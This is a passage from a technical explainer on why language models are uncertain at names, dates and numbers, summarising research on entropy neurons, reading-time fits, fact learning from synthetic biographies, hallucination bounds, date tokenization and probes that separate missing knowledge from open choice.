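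Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that have this effect, called entropy neurons. A neuron is a single unit in one of the model's layers that, when active, adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the hidden state. Most neurons in the last layer make particular tokens more or less probable, but entropy neurons add to parts of the hidden state that have almost no influence on the choice of token. Just before the final conversion, the model divides the hidden state by its overall size, so when an entropy neuron adds a large amount to these parts, everything else shrinks. The scores of all the tokens move closer together, which makes the distribution flatter but leaves the order of the tokens almost the same.

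For example, suppose two tokens have scores of 6 and 3. Their probabilities depend on the difference between the scores, and a difference of 3 gives the first token about 95%. If an entropy neuron halves both scores, the difference falls to 1.5 and the first token gets about 82%, so the model is less certain but still ranks the same token first.

In GPT-2 small, one entropy neuron was especially active during the repeated passages. When the researchers stopped its activity from rising above its average during the first copy of the passage, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%, meaning the model became much more certain. When they disabled three induction heads instead, the neuron's activity dropped almost to its first-copy level. This suggests that the neuron responds to some signal that copying is under way.

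The neuron is also active outside repetition. For example, one web page misspelled "mesotherapy" as "Mesotheraphy". After "Mes", GPT-2 small gave a high probability to the usual ending, "otherapy", and the neuron reduced the spike in surprisal at the misspelled ending. Across many tokens, the neuron slightly raised surprisal when the model's prediction was correct and lowered it when the model was confidently wrong.

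Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in several families of models, though the effects varied from model to model. The largest of these models, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, is small by current standards, so the results don't show how much today's largest models rely on the same mechanism.

### Inside a name

Names are hard to predict at first but easy to complete. Pagnoni and colleagues plotted the entropy of each byte in a sentence about *Game of Thrones* that ends with the name of its author, George R.R. Martin. The entropy crossed their threshold at the "G" and again at the "e" that follows, then stayed low for the rest of the name.

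Larger models are particularly good at predicting names. The clearest evidence is still the comparison with human reading times in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*. According to surprisal theory, the less predictable a word is, the longer it takes to read. Oh and Schuler tested 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used reading times from 181 people who read ten stories, pressing a key to reveal each word, and from ten people whose eyes were tracked as they read 67 newspaper editorials.

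For each model, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted reading times from surprisal and basic features such as word length. Within each family, the larger the model, the worse its surprisal predicted reading times. Names, whose reading times the regressions underpredicted, contributed most to this trend in every family and for both sets of readers. Other nouns and adjectives followed the same pattern. The largest model's average surprisal on these words was typically more than 2 bits lower than the smallest model's, while the gap for words like "can" and "should" was less than 1 bit.

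Oh and Schuler attribute the drop in surprisal for names to the strong link between parts such as "Elvis" and "Presley". This is plausible, but their analysis put every word of a name in the same group, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from second words like "Presley" and how much from the larger models also being better at predicting "Elvis".

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, offer a different explanation for the overall trend. They argue that reading times depend mostly on very local statistics, such as how often a word occurs and how often it follows the word before it, because readers usually spend less than a quarter of a second on a word, probably too little time to take full account of everything that came earlier. In their data from 470 readers, surprisal calculated from a word's frequency alone, or from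 just the preceding word, tracked reading times better than surprisal based on longer sequences. They also followed several families of models through training. The models' surprisal matched reading times best at about the stage when their predictions most resembled these simple statistics, and the match got worse as the models learned to use more of the context.

On Michaelov and Levy's view, famous names like "Elvis Presley" should not be the main problem, because readers can guess "Presley" from "Elvis" alone. The main problem would be names that a large model predicts from clues much further back, which readers have no time to use. Michaelov and Levy did not analyse names separately, so this remains a guess.

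Neither account covers every case. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Chinese models of five sizes, up to 1.4 billion parameters, and tested them on three collections of Chinese eye-tracking data. For short passages in the style of Wikipedia, the benefit of adding surprisal when predicting total reading time fell from 100 for the smallest model to 28 for the largest, on a log-likelihood scale. For news reports, the benefit peaked at a middle size. For a detective novel, it rose steadily from 1,216 to 2,642. Similarity to simple word statistics helped explain the first two results but not the third. The models were much smaller than the largest English ones, so the trend for the novel might still reverse in larger models.

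Reading times may also measure more than predictability. In *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026), Timkey, Dillon and Linzen studied sentences such as "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", which mislead readers about their grammar until a later word corrects them. Readers took more than 300 milliseconds longer over the misleading version of such sentences than over a clear one, but GPT-2's surprisal predicted a delay of only about 8 milliseconds. One possible reason was that models keep more interpretations of a sentence open than people can, so the researchers used models that parse sentences explicitly and limited how many interpretations these models could keep. The predicted delay grew, but it remained far too short even when they forced the models to follow only the wrong interpretation. They conclude that readers probably do extra work that surprisal does not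 capture, such as going back to reinterpret the sentence.

Something similar may apply to names. Oh and Schuler cite earlier research in which people took longer over names than over ordinary nouns because names bring associations to mind. If so, part of the gap comes from the associations people make after they recognise "Presley", and a slow reading time doesn't mean they didn't expect the name.

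The table below illustrates how averaging surprisal over the parts of a name can mislead. The surprisals for the three names are invented, and each initial or word counts as one token.

| Name | Surprisal of each part (bits) | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elvis Presley | 11.0, 0.2 | 5.6 | 11.2 |
| George R. R. Martin | 7.0, 3.8, 0.3, 0.1 | 2.8 | 11.2 |
| John Smith | 5.0, 6.2 | 5.6 | 11.2 |

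All three names are equally improbable, but their averages are very different. The average for "George R. R. Martin" is lower than the 3.24 bits of the treaty sentence, even though the name's first word is a clear spike. The spike can also come later in a name. "John" is so common that it gives little information about the surname, and "Smith" is harder to predict. The total avoids both problems because it depends only on the probability of the full name.

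Repetition makes averages even less informative. If an article mentions Elvis Presley ten times, the first mention has a total surprisal of 11.2 bits, because the model has to predict which person the article is about. If each later mention has only half a bit, because the model can copy the name, the average is 1.6 bits per mention.

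## Why names, dates and numbers are hard to predict

A language model's uncertainty rises sharply at a name, date or number when three conditions hold together. In "The treaty was signed in Lisbon in 1871", any place could grammatically replace Lisbon and any year could replace 1871, so there are many candidates. Nothing earlier in the sentence indicates which candidate is right. And if the treaty is obscure, the training text may have mentioned it once or never, so the model has no stored answer.

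A word is usually easy to predict when one of these conditions fails. Any of the seven days of the week could grammatically follow "The day after Monday is", but the context determines which one. Thousands of city names could follow "The capital of France is", and Paris can't be deduced from those words alone, but training text repeats the fact so often that a model is almost certain of it.

### What a birth date costs

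Web text is poorly suited to measuring how much a missing fact worsens a model's predictions, because researchers rarely know which facts the model saw in training, or how often. Using invented people avoids this problem. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, made up 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They drew every attribute at random and independently of the others, except the place of work, which is the city of the employer's headquarters. One of their biographies begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996."

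Birth dates in this dataset come from 200 years, 12 months and 28 days, which makes 67,200 possible dates. A model that has learned the format but knows nothing about Forger can do no better than treat them all as equally likely:

$$\log_2(200 \times 12 \times 28) = 7.6 + 3.6 + 4.8 = 16.0 \text{ bits}$$

The table compares that model with one that has learned about her and gives each part of the right date a probability of 99%. Each part counts as one token.

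| Next token | Possible values | Surprisal without knowledge (bits) | Surprisal with knowledge (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | 12 | 3.6 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 28 | 4.8 | 0.01 |
| , | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1996 | 200 | 7.6 | 0.01 |
| Whole date | 67,200 | 16.0 | 0.04 |

The words around the date add much less to the loss. Each sentence has about 50 possible wordings, so the choice of wording adds at most 5.6 bits, most of it early in the sentence. Once the wording is clear, a model can predict the remaining words almost perfectly. Knowing about Forger doesn't reduce this loss, because the wording doesn't depend on her.

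The same biography also gives Princeton as the city where Forger grew up and Menlo Park as the city where she works. Both are place names with the same grammatical role, but Princeton is much harder for a model to predict. Her birth city was chosen independently from several hundred possibilities, so a model can learn it only from a biography of Forger. Menlo Park comes after the name of her employer, Meta Platforms, which determines it. The dataset has at most about 1,000 employers for 100,000 people, so the average employer appears at least a hundred times, which gives a model many chances to learn where its headquarters are.

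The figure of 16 bits depends on all dates being equally likely, which is seldom true of real dates. If an article describes a current student, a reader might narrow the year to ten possibilities. The year then accounts for 3.3 bits instead of 7.6, and the whole date for 11.7. The day and month remain just as hard to predict, because almost nothing in a person's life story indicates them.

Whether a model can recall a fact also depends on how it is prompted. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on the biographies, then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on questions and answers about half of the people, and asked about the other half. Models that had seen one biography per person could reproduce the text but mostly couldn't answer the questions. A companion paper, *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023), reports average accuracy of 9.7% after one biography per person, and over 96.6%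 after five with different wordings and shuffled sentences.

Allen-Zhu and Li examined the models' hidden states to find out why. When a model had trained on varied biographies of a person, a simple readout of the hidden state at the person's name could recover the attributes. When it had trained on only one biography, the information was spread over the other words of the text, and a question that lacked those words could not retrieve it. Such a model would probably have very low surprisal at "1996" after the original wording, but high surprisal after a question.

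### How a model learns who was born when

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) adapts these biographies to track the surprisal of facts during training. Each person has a unique three-part name and six attributes. Every sentence gives the person's full name and indicates the attribute before stating its value, as in "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai." A model that had learned every biography could therefore predict every value with no surprisal.

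They wrote 25 wordings for each attribute. For each person, they used 20 in training and kept five for testing. Every time the person came up, they generated a new biography with the attributes in a new order. Low surprisal in the test therefore can't come from memorising the sentence.

Their main measure, the attribute loss, adds up the surprisal of all the tokens in a value and averages the totals over the six attributes. They compare it with a no-knowledge baseline, the lowest loss available to a model that knows how common each value is but nothing about individuals. This baseline is the entropy of the attribute values. Since the values are equally likely, it is the average logarithm of the number of options:

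$$\text{baseline} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{a=1}^{6} \log_2 K_a$$

Here $K_a$ is the number of possible values of attribute $a$. Given the sizes of their lists, the baseline is about 9.8 bits per attribute.

| Attribute | Possible values | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | about 74,400 | 16.2 |
| Birthplace | 800 | 9.6 |
| Current city | 800 | 9.6 |
| Company | 500 | 9.0 |
| University | 200 | 7.6 |
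| Major | 100 | 6.6 |
| Average | | 9.8 |

(The dates cost slightly more than in Allen-Zhu and Li's dataset because the days run from 1 to 31 in every month, which produces the odd 31 February.)

The standard experiment used 64,000 people and a small transformer with 44 million parameters. Training lasted 16,000 steps of 128 biographies, or about 32 biographies per person. The attribute loss went through three phases:

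1. It fell quickly to the baseline. The model had learned which cities, companies and dates exist and where in a sentence each kind belongs.
2. It stayed at the baseline, and the model got almost no attribute right. A model at this stage can write a well-formed biography in which every particular is a guess.
3. It fell below the baseline as the model began to connect particular people with their attributes.

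The middle plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. Zucchet and colleagues considered two explanations. Training may get stuck there for a while, as optimisation can where the loss is nearly flat. Or the model may need to see several biographies of the same person before there is evidence that the person's birth date stays the same from one biography to the next. With more people, biographies of the same person appear further apart in training, so the near-proportional growth favours the second explanation.

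The three phases also appeared with other learning rates and batch sizes, with models of up to 400 million parameters, and with a recurrent network in place of attention. All of these models are tiny by current standards and were trained only on biographies. The order in which they learned, with the format first and the particulars much later, is more likely to carry over to other models than the length of any phase.

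### The path from a name to a birth date

Something does change during the plateau, although the loss doesn't show it. Earlier studies of trained language models had traced how they recall a fact about a person, and Zucchet and colleagues looked for signs of the same path:

1. In the first layer, attention gathers the parts of the name at its last token, so that one position represents "James Frida Zhu" as a whole.
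2. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, work like a lookup table. The name goes in, and what the model has stored about that person comes out at the same position.
3. When the sentence reaches the value, attention in the final layer goes back to the name and picks out the stored item that fits the sentence, such as the birthplace after "is a native of".

Training has trouble storing facts about people until the model can connect its prediction back to the person's name. When the model gets "Shanghai" wrong, the correction should go to whatever it stores under Zhu's name, but without that connection it is spread over irrelevant words.

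To test this, the researchers trained a reference model and saved copies of it at different stages. They then restarted training from the original weights, but made the new model use the attention patterns (the weight each position gives to every earlier one) of one saved copy. With patterns from after the plateau, the plateau disappeared. Patterns from very early in training worked worse than untrained ones. At that stage, the model attends to the words that indicate the type of attribute and largely ignores the name, so it can guess a plausible city but can't find the right one.

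This is good evidence that the plateau is the time the model needs to build useful attention patterns. It is less certain that the patterns form this particular path. The evidence for the path is that attention from the value back to the name rose throughout the plateau, and Zucchet and colleagues call that analysis purely correlational.

How often each person appears also matters. When some people appeared more often than others, the plateau was shorter because the model could build the path from the frequent ones, but the rarest people took longest to learn. In one run with 128,000 people, 8,000 "celebrities" appeared eight times as often as everyone else, with about 89 biographies for each celebrity and 11 for each of the others. The model predicted the celebrities' attributes confidently and correctly, and got about half of everyone else's right. Real text is far more uneven, and many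 people in it appear once.

### Confidence about strangers

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in the training data. The model had no information about their attributes, so the best loss it could achieve on them was the baseline. Its loss stayed at the baseline through the plateau. Soon after it started to learn about the people in its training data, its loss on the other 16,000 rose above the baseline, which means it was giving too much probability to wrong values.

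The spike in entropy at a date can disappear without the model learning anything, if the model puts too much probability on one guess. A model that knows nothing about a person and spreads its probability evenly over the 67,200 possible dates has 16 bits of entropy and 16 bits of surprisal. If it instead gives half its probability to a single date and spreads the other half evenly, its entropy drops to 9 bits, but the surprisal of the true date is almost always 17 bits. If it gives 99% to one date, its entropy is about a quarter of a bit and the surprisal of the true date is almost always 22.7 bits.

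The likely cause is that a new name resembles some stored names, so the lookup returns something for it. On average, the model was still less confident about people it had not learned about than about those it had, so its confidence gives some indication of which facts to distrust. The later discussion of error detection covers how much of this difference remains in larger models.

Misplaced confidence also makes it harder to add facts later. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on new people, its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Including the old biographies in the fine-tuning data helped only partly.

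### Facts that appear once in training

Training text covers millions of people, and for many of them it gives a birthday once or not at all. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show how the number of such facts limits a base model's accuracy. As their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", but his birthday is in autumn. When they asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of his dissertation, each gave a different wrong title and a different wrong year.

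Their argument uses the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical tool that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. It estimates the chance that the next item in a sample will be new as the share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once. Suppose a corpus contains ten statements of birthdays. Five give Einstein's, three give Darwin's, and the other two are about people the corpus mentions only once. Those two make up 20% of the statements, so the chance that the next birthday statement is about somebody new is about 20%.

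Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, $sr$. They prove a bound for facts that follow no pattern, where the right answer to each question is equally likely to be any of the options. If a model learns from $N$ examples, then with a probability of at least 99% its error rate satisfies

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; sr - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

$|E|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for a birthday. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and how often things occur in the text.

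"Why Language Models Hallucinate" sums up its result with a birthday example: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This leaves out the formula's correction terms, which lower the guaranteed minimum error rate to 15.3% for a well-calibrated model ($\delta = 0$) trained on 10 million birthday statements, and to 18.9% with a billion. The paper also proves that a calibrated method exists whose error rate is no higher than about the share of facts that appear exactly once, so for large collections of facts the bound is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated method can achieve.

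The errors in the bound come from people who are not in the training data at all, so a model could memorise every one-off fact and still make these errors. The one-off facts only provide an estimate of how often such people will come up.

If a person never appeared in the training data, a calibrated model spreads its probability for their birthday evenly over 365 dates. This distribution has an entropy of 8.5 bits, and a date sampled from it is wrong 364 times out of 365. Both the entropy and the error rate are high because the model has no information about which date is correct. A base model will still produce a date because its training text has dates at that point in a sentence.

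The bound follows from a more general result about telling true statements from false ones. Suppose a test contains half true statements and half random false ones, and a statement is classified as true if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. The rate at which the model generates errors is then at least about twice the rate at which this rule misclassifies statements in the test. For an unknown birthday, every date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The rule therefore classifies every date as false, including the correct one, and is wrong on half of the test. Doubling that rate and applying a small correction gives a generation error rate of at least 99.5%, close to the 364/365 above.

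A model should be calibrated after pretraining because pretraining minimises cross-entropy. If the model gave all the answers above the threshold too much probability in total, scaling them all down by the same factor would lower its cross-entropy, so pretraining should remove mismatches of this kind. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text very badly.

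### Tests of the bound and replies to it

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by varying how often facts recur. They trained bigram models, which predict each word from the one before, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. That is about half the increase the birthday example suggests. The bound allows for this, because miscalibration also rose and the formula subtracts it, but it means the share of one-off facts is not enough to predict the error rate.

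They found the same direction of effect in four small transformers fine-tuned on synthetic biographies. Repeating 5% of the training examples ten times in the last stage of training cut false statements by about 40% in one of them, T5-small, even though the share of one-off facts stayed the same. The repetition made the model overconfident about the repeated facts, so it strayed into uncertain ones less often. It can also make a model bring up the repeated facts too often, and for the two GPT-2 models the same late repetition increased false statements. (Kalai and Vempala, who first derived the bound, reviewed the paper.)

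References to publications are an awkward case for the theory. People mention a published work in many places, so few of its details should appear only once in the training text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), in which Kalai and Vempala introduced the bound, therefore found no statistical need for a model to invent titles, yet models have invented many. The later journal version by Kalai and colleagues, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), acknowledges this and suggests that a neural network may just store titles less well than a database does. The bound is a minimum, so these errors don't contradict it, but they mean that rarity can't explain every invented name or date. A model can get a fact wrong even when it is common in the training text.

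In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object that Kalai and Vempala's original version assumes all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true, and that false ones vastly outnumber true ones. Under those assumptions, a model could almost never say anything both new and true. The researchers argue that in science, some untested ideas are much more plausible than others. If the plausible ones have an even chance of being true, a model that proposes them will make, on average, one discovery for each falsehood. In their experiments on materials and on gene regulation, models trained on data with more one-off facts made more correct predictions about results published later.

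How well a model can guess a fact it hasn't read depends on the kind of fact. *The Shining* was published in 1977, but no rule determines that year. A stranger's birthday is similarly arbitrary, so the assumption that a model can only guess at random is nearly correct there. For a birthplace, that assumption is too pessimistic. If a person's whole career took place in Portugal, Lisbon is a much better guess than a random city, and a model that had never read where she was born would still be right some of the time.

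*Innovation* (2026) starts from the model instead of the corpus. It measures how much probability a model gives to statements that were not in its training data, and uses that to calculate how much must go to false ones. If one unseen birthday claim in 365 is true and nothing distinguishes it from the others, then on average at least 364/365 of that probability goes to false claims. This shows that the errors depend on the model giving a specific answer. The paper still assumes that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so the objection about plausible guesses applies here too.

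Errors are not inevitable in a finished chatbot. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer questions using a database and a calculator, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never be wrong. Their bound applies to models that match the statistics of text, which is what pretraining produces.

### Where the tokens put the uncertainty

A date can have a total surprisal of 16 bits even though no single token in it exceeds 8, because the tokenizer splits the date into pieces. Where it splits the date determines which tokens carry the uncertainty. In a profile of a university student, for example, a model might give a probability of 10% to each birth year from 1998 to 2007. The correct year then has a surprisal of 3.3 bits. The table shows how those bits are divided among the tokens for two of the years.

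| How the tokenizer cuts the year | Born in 2002 (bits) | Born in 1998 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Two digits and two digits | 0.3 + 3.0 | 2.3 + 1.0 |
| Three digits and one digit | 0.3 + 3.0 | 2.3 + 1.0 |
| Four single digits | 0.3 + 0 + 0 + 3.0 | 2.3 + 0 + 0 + 1.0 |

In "born in 2002", the start of the year is easy to predict because eight of the ten candidates begin with 200, so almost all the uncertainty is in the final digit. In "born in 1998", the start is the hardest part to predict because only two candidates begin with 19. After that, the choice is between 8 and 9. The entropy at the first piece of the year is only 0.7 bits, which could wrongly suggest that the model is fairly sure of the date.

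The same thing happens to Forger's birth year. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025), which reuses Allen-Zhu and Li's method, draws birth years from the 200 between 1900 and 2099. If the tokenizer splits "1996" into "19" and "96", the first token carries 1 bit of uncertainty and the second carries 6.6. If it splits the year into "199" and "6", they carry 4.3 and 3.3 bits.

Some tokenizers split dates without regard to year, month and day. *Date Fragments* gives the example of "20250312", which common tokenizers split into "202", "503" and "12". The middle token contains the last digit of the year and the whole month. A model that knew only the decade would have to predict one of 120 combinations of year and month in that token, for a surprisal of 6.9 bits. This figure is a calculation, since the paper measured accuracy rather than surprisal. It found that heavy splitting was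 associated with accuracy drops of up to 10 percentage points on uncommon dates, such as historical and future ones. Those dates are also rare in training text, which may explain part of the drop.

An ordinary tokenizer may join "1990" and the full stop after it into one token, which would mix the surprisal of the year with that of the full stop. Zucchet and colleagues avoided this by inserting the attribute values after tokenizing the rest of the sentence, so that every value had its own tokens.

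In a long number, the token with the highest surprisal may also be the one that matters least. Suppose a model can estimate a town's size and has to predict its population, 48,213. It might have a good chance of getting "48" right, but "213" is one of a thousand possible endings and has a surprisal of about 10 bits if all are equally likely. If the writer rounds to 48,000, the surprisal is much lower because "000" is a common ending. A wrong final group changes the population by at most 2%, while a wrong "48" could give the town the population of a city. In a year, however, readers usually need the last digits.

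## Missing knowledge and open choices

A spike at a name or a date doesn't prove that the model lacks a fact. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the Swedish lake Vänern. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one good continuation, so a model that is unsure of the next word lacks a fact. "Vänern is" could continue with "a", "the", "located" or many other words, so a model with every fact about the lake would still be unsure.

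In the cross-entropy identity, an open choice adds to the source entropy and missing knowledge adds to the divergence. Suppose a model has to predict the year of a treaty in a history book and the year a character was born in a new short story, and in both cases it assigns a probability of 1% to each year from 1801 to 1900. Every historian who writes about the treaty gives the year as 1871, but the author of the story could equally well have picked any of the 100 years.

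| Year to predict | Source entropy (bits) | Divergence (bits) | Average surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty in a history book | 0 | 6.64 | 6.64 |
| Birth in a new short story | 6.64 | 0 | 6.64 |

The model's distribution is the same in both rows, so no one can tell from its entropy which row applies. More training could reduce the treaty's 6.64 bits to almost zero, but it could not reduce the story's.

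Real cases mix missing knowledge with open choice. The treaty's spike is almost all missing knowledge, but if 2% of historians copy a mistaken 1872, the source entropy is 0.14 bits, and even a perfect model would have that much surprisal on average. The story's spike is almost all open choice, but authors probably prefer some years to others. If half of them choose among the same 20 years and the other half among the remaining 80, the source entropy is 6.32 bits, and a model that treats all 100 years as equally likely could still lower its average surprisal by 0.32 bits.

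The difference matters most when the model writes the text itself. A year drawn from this distribution will be wrong 99 times out of 100 in the history book, but in the story any of the years is acceptable unless it contradicts the earlier plot.

### A larger model as a stand-in for the truth

Since the source's probabilities are unknown, Ahdritz and colleagues used a much larger model as a stand-in, on the assumption that larger models come closer to them. They labelled tokens in three steps:

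1. They ran a small model over a text and kept the tokens where its entropy fell within a narrow band, such as 2 to 3 bits.
2. They ran a large model from the same family over the same text.
3. Where the large model's entropy was close to zero (below about 0.2), they labelled the small model's uncertainty as missing knowledge. Where the large model's entropy was in the same band as the small one's, they labelled it as open choice.

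In their main experiments, the small model was LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, and the large one was LLaMA with 30 or 65 billion. The text came from Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended. This was necessary because a large model that has memorised a passage predicts every word in it with certainty, including words the writer chose freely.

The researchers highlighted the tokens on which the two models' entropies differed. The tokens where only the large model was nearly certain tended to be dates, people and technical terms. This is the most direct evidence that spikes at names and dates often come from missing knowledge. But it is based on reading highlighted passages. The researchers did not count how many of these tokens belonged to each type, or what share of all uncertain dates fell into this group.

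### Reading the difference from inside the small model

Ahdritz and colleagues then tested whether the label can be predicted from the small model alone. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. The probes worked best on hidden states from the small model's middle layers. Once trained, a probe doesn't need the large model.

They scored the probes by AUC (area under the curve), which here is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen missing-knowledge token than to a randomly chosen open-choice token. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. The table shows results for linear probes trained only on Wikipedia and tested on four kinds of text, for tokens where the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits.

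| Small and large model | Wikipedia | Code | European Parliament | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The drop in accuracy from Wikipedia to code matters because a probe could do well on one kind of text by learning patterns specific to that text, such as which words usually precede a date. The LLaMA probes kept most of their accuracy on code, which suggests that they learned something more general. The Pythia probe lost much more of its accuracy.

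Choosing the best cutoff on the small model's own entropy gave an AUC of only 0.54 for the LLaMA pairs. That is close to chance by design, because every token in the test came from the same narrow band of entropy. Outside that band, the small model's entropy predicts the large model's fairly well. Among tokens with similar entropy, the hidden state separates missing knowledge from open choices, while the entropy value does not.

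The test was also easier than real use would be. It left out every token where the large model's entropy lay between the two groups. When the researchers put those tokens back and split the groups at 1 bit, accuracy for the 7B and 65B pair fell from 85% to about 75%. They also balanced the test so that each label had half the tokens. They report that on ordinary text, where the labels are unevenly split, the method is usually right when it flags a token as missing knowledge but misses many such tokens.

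### Repeating the prompt with a candidate answer

Training a probe requires labels from a large model, so Ahdritz and colleagues also looked for a method that uses only the small model. They reasoned that if a model lacks a fact, it should readily copy that fact from another document, whereas seeing one more example of an open choice should hardly change its prediction for the next one.

Given the prompt "Vänern is the largest lake in", the small model proposes its most probable next tokens, say "Sweden" and "Finland". For each candidate, the researchers build a new prompt from the original prompt completed with that candidate, a marker for the start of a new document, and the original prompt again without an ending. They run the model on each new prompt and keep the lowest entropy. If a single earlier document ending in "Finland" is enough to make the model nearly certain of "Finland", the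 researchers count the original uncertainty as missing knowledge. With the prompt "Vänern is a", the model should still be unsure of the next word after seeing one completed copy.

They first tested the idea by training a model with about 100 million parameters on an artificial language of question-and-answer pairs, where each answer was 0 or 1. For half the types of question, the answer was random but fixed, so the model could memorise it. For the others, the answer was drawn afresh every time. The first digit of each question indicated whether its answer was fixed. After training, the researchers picked questions for which the model gave both answers about equal probability, then put an example answer in the prompt. The model followed the example on questions with fixed answers and ignored it on the others.

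The model also followed wrong examples, so the test can show that a fact is missing but not what the fact is. In the Vänern case, "Finland" would lower the entropy about as much as "Sweden".

On real text, the test did much worse than the probes. When the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA was the small model, the AUC was between 0.68 and 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the model's ordinary entropy. With the 30-billion model as the small one and the 65-billion as the large one, it was 0.61. In one pairing, removing the marker between the two copies cut the AUC from 0.68 to 0.56. The test failed for Pythia, with an AUC of about 0.54 at most, no better than ordinary entropy.

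### Where the labels go wrong

Both methods are designed to reproduce labels that depend on the large model, which also lacks many facts. If neither model has learned the date of an obscure treaty, both spread their probability over many years, and this counts as an open choice under the labelling rule. Facts that occur once or never in the training text are most likely to be missing from both models, so the labels probably understate how much of the uncertainty at names and dates is missing knowledge. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their open-choice group as a catch-all that also includes mixtures of the two kinds of uncertainty.

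The rule can also mislabel free choices as missing knowledge. Larger models memorise more text, and in a memorised passage they can be certain of a word even where the writer could have chosen another. They also learn patterns that a person might take for free choice, such as obscure idioms and archaic verb forms. The rule depends only on whether the large model is certain, so a token still gets the missing-knowledge label when the large model is certain of the wrong year. The label happens to be correct, but the large model can't supply the right year.

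The researchers tried to avoid using the large model by writing questions from Wikidata, a database of facts related to Wikipedia. Asking who wrote a given book has one right answer, while asking for a book by a given author can have many. They kept only authors with at least five recorded books, and applied the same minimum to other pairs, such as places and countries. They could not write varied enough prompts before publication, and the models often did not treat the prompts as intended. Clean examples of the two kinds of uncertainty are apparently hard to produce, even deliberately.

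Using the 65-billion-parameter model instead of the 30-billion one made little difference. Both are from 2023 and are small compared with current models, so using a current one would change the labels of some of these tokens, most likely from open choice to missing knowledge.

### Which tokens improve with scale

If more training and larger models reduce only missing knowledge, surprisal should keep falling at some tokens and stay the same at others. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) tested something close to this in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, using OPT, a family of open models that share a tokenizer and training data. They used copies of six models, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, saved at different points in training.

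One study tracked the model's perplexity on each token of a held-out text from one copy of the model to the next and fitted a straight line to it. A token was counted as still being learned if its perplexity fell reliably, as being forgotten if it rose reliably, and as already learned if it stayed within 5% of its average at the start and the end. About 60% of tokens fell into one of these groups, and the rest fluctuated too much to classify.

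The learned tokens were mostly prepositions, determiners such as "the", and punctuation. Tokens that had stopped improving in a model with 1.3 billion parameters had also stopped improving in larger ones. Tokens that had stopped improving in the 175-billion-parameter model were still improving in smaller ones. So as models grow, the set of learned tokens seems to start with function words and expand to other tokens.

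The name "already learned" may overstate what the model has learned, since the criterion measures change in surprisal, not its level. A token whose surprisal stays at 6 bits throughout training also meets the criterion, and an open choice should show that pattern. Xia and colleagues did not separate learned tokens from open choices.

Predictions for a smaller group of tokens got worse during training. Larger models also got worse at first on the tokens that the 1.3-billion-parameter model was forgetting, but they later improved. The researchers could not work out what these tokens had in common.

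They also looked for text that small models find more probable than large ones do. Two attempts failed:

- They replaced between 20% and 100% of the tokens in human text with random ones. Larger models still had lower perplexity, even when all of the tokens were random.
- They collected the wrong options from 74 sets of multiple-choice questions. Larger models had lower perplexity on these too, although the gap between right and wrong options widened.

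A larger model doesn't always give false statements a lower probability, because it is also better at predicting their wording, and this can outweigh what it has learned about the facts.

Their third attempt, which worked, generated text by subtracting the 30-billion model's probabilities from the 125-million model's at each token, discarding the negative results and rescaling the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "The capital of Australia is" the small model gives Sydney 0.5 and Canberra 0.3, and the large one gives them 0.05 and 0.9. Sydney's difference is 0.45 and Canberra's is −0.6, so Canberra is discarded and the method writes Sydney. The method can only produce tokens that the small model rates as more likely than the large one does.

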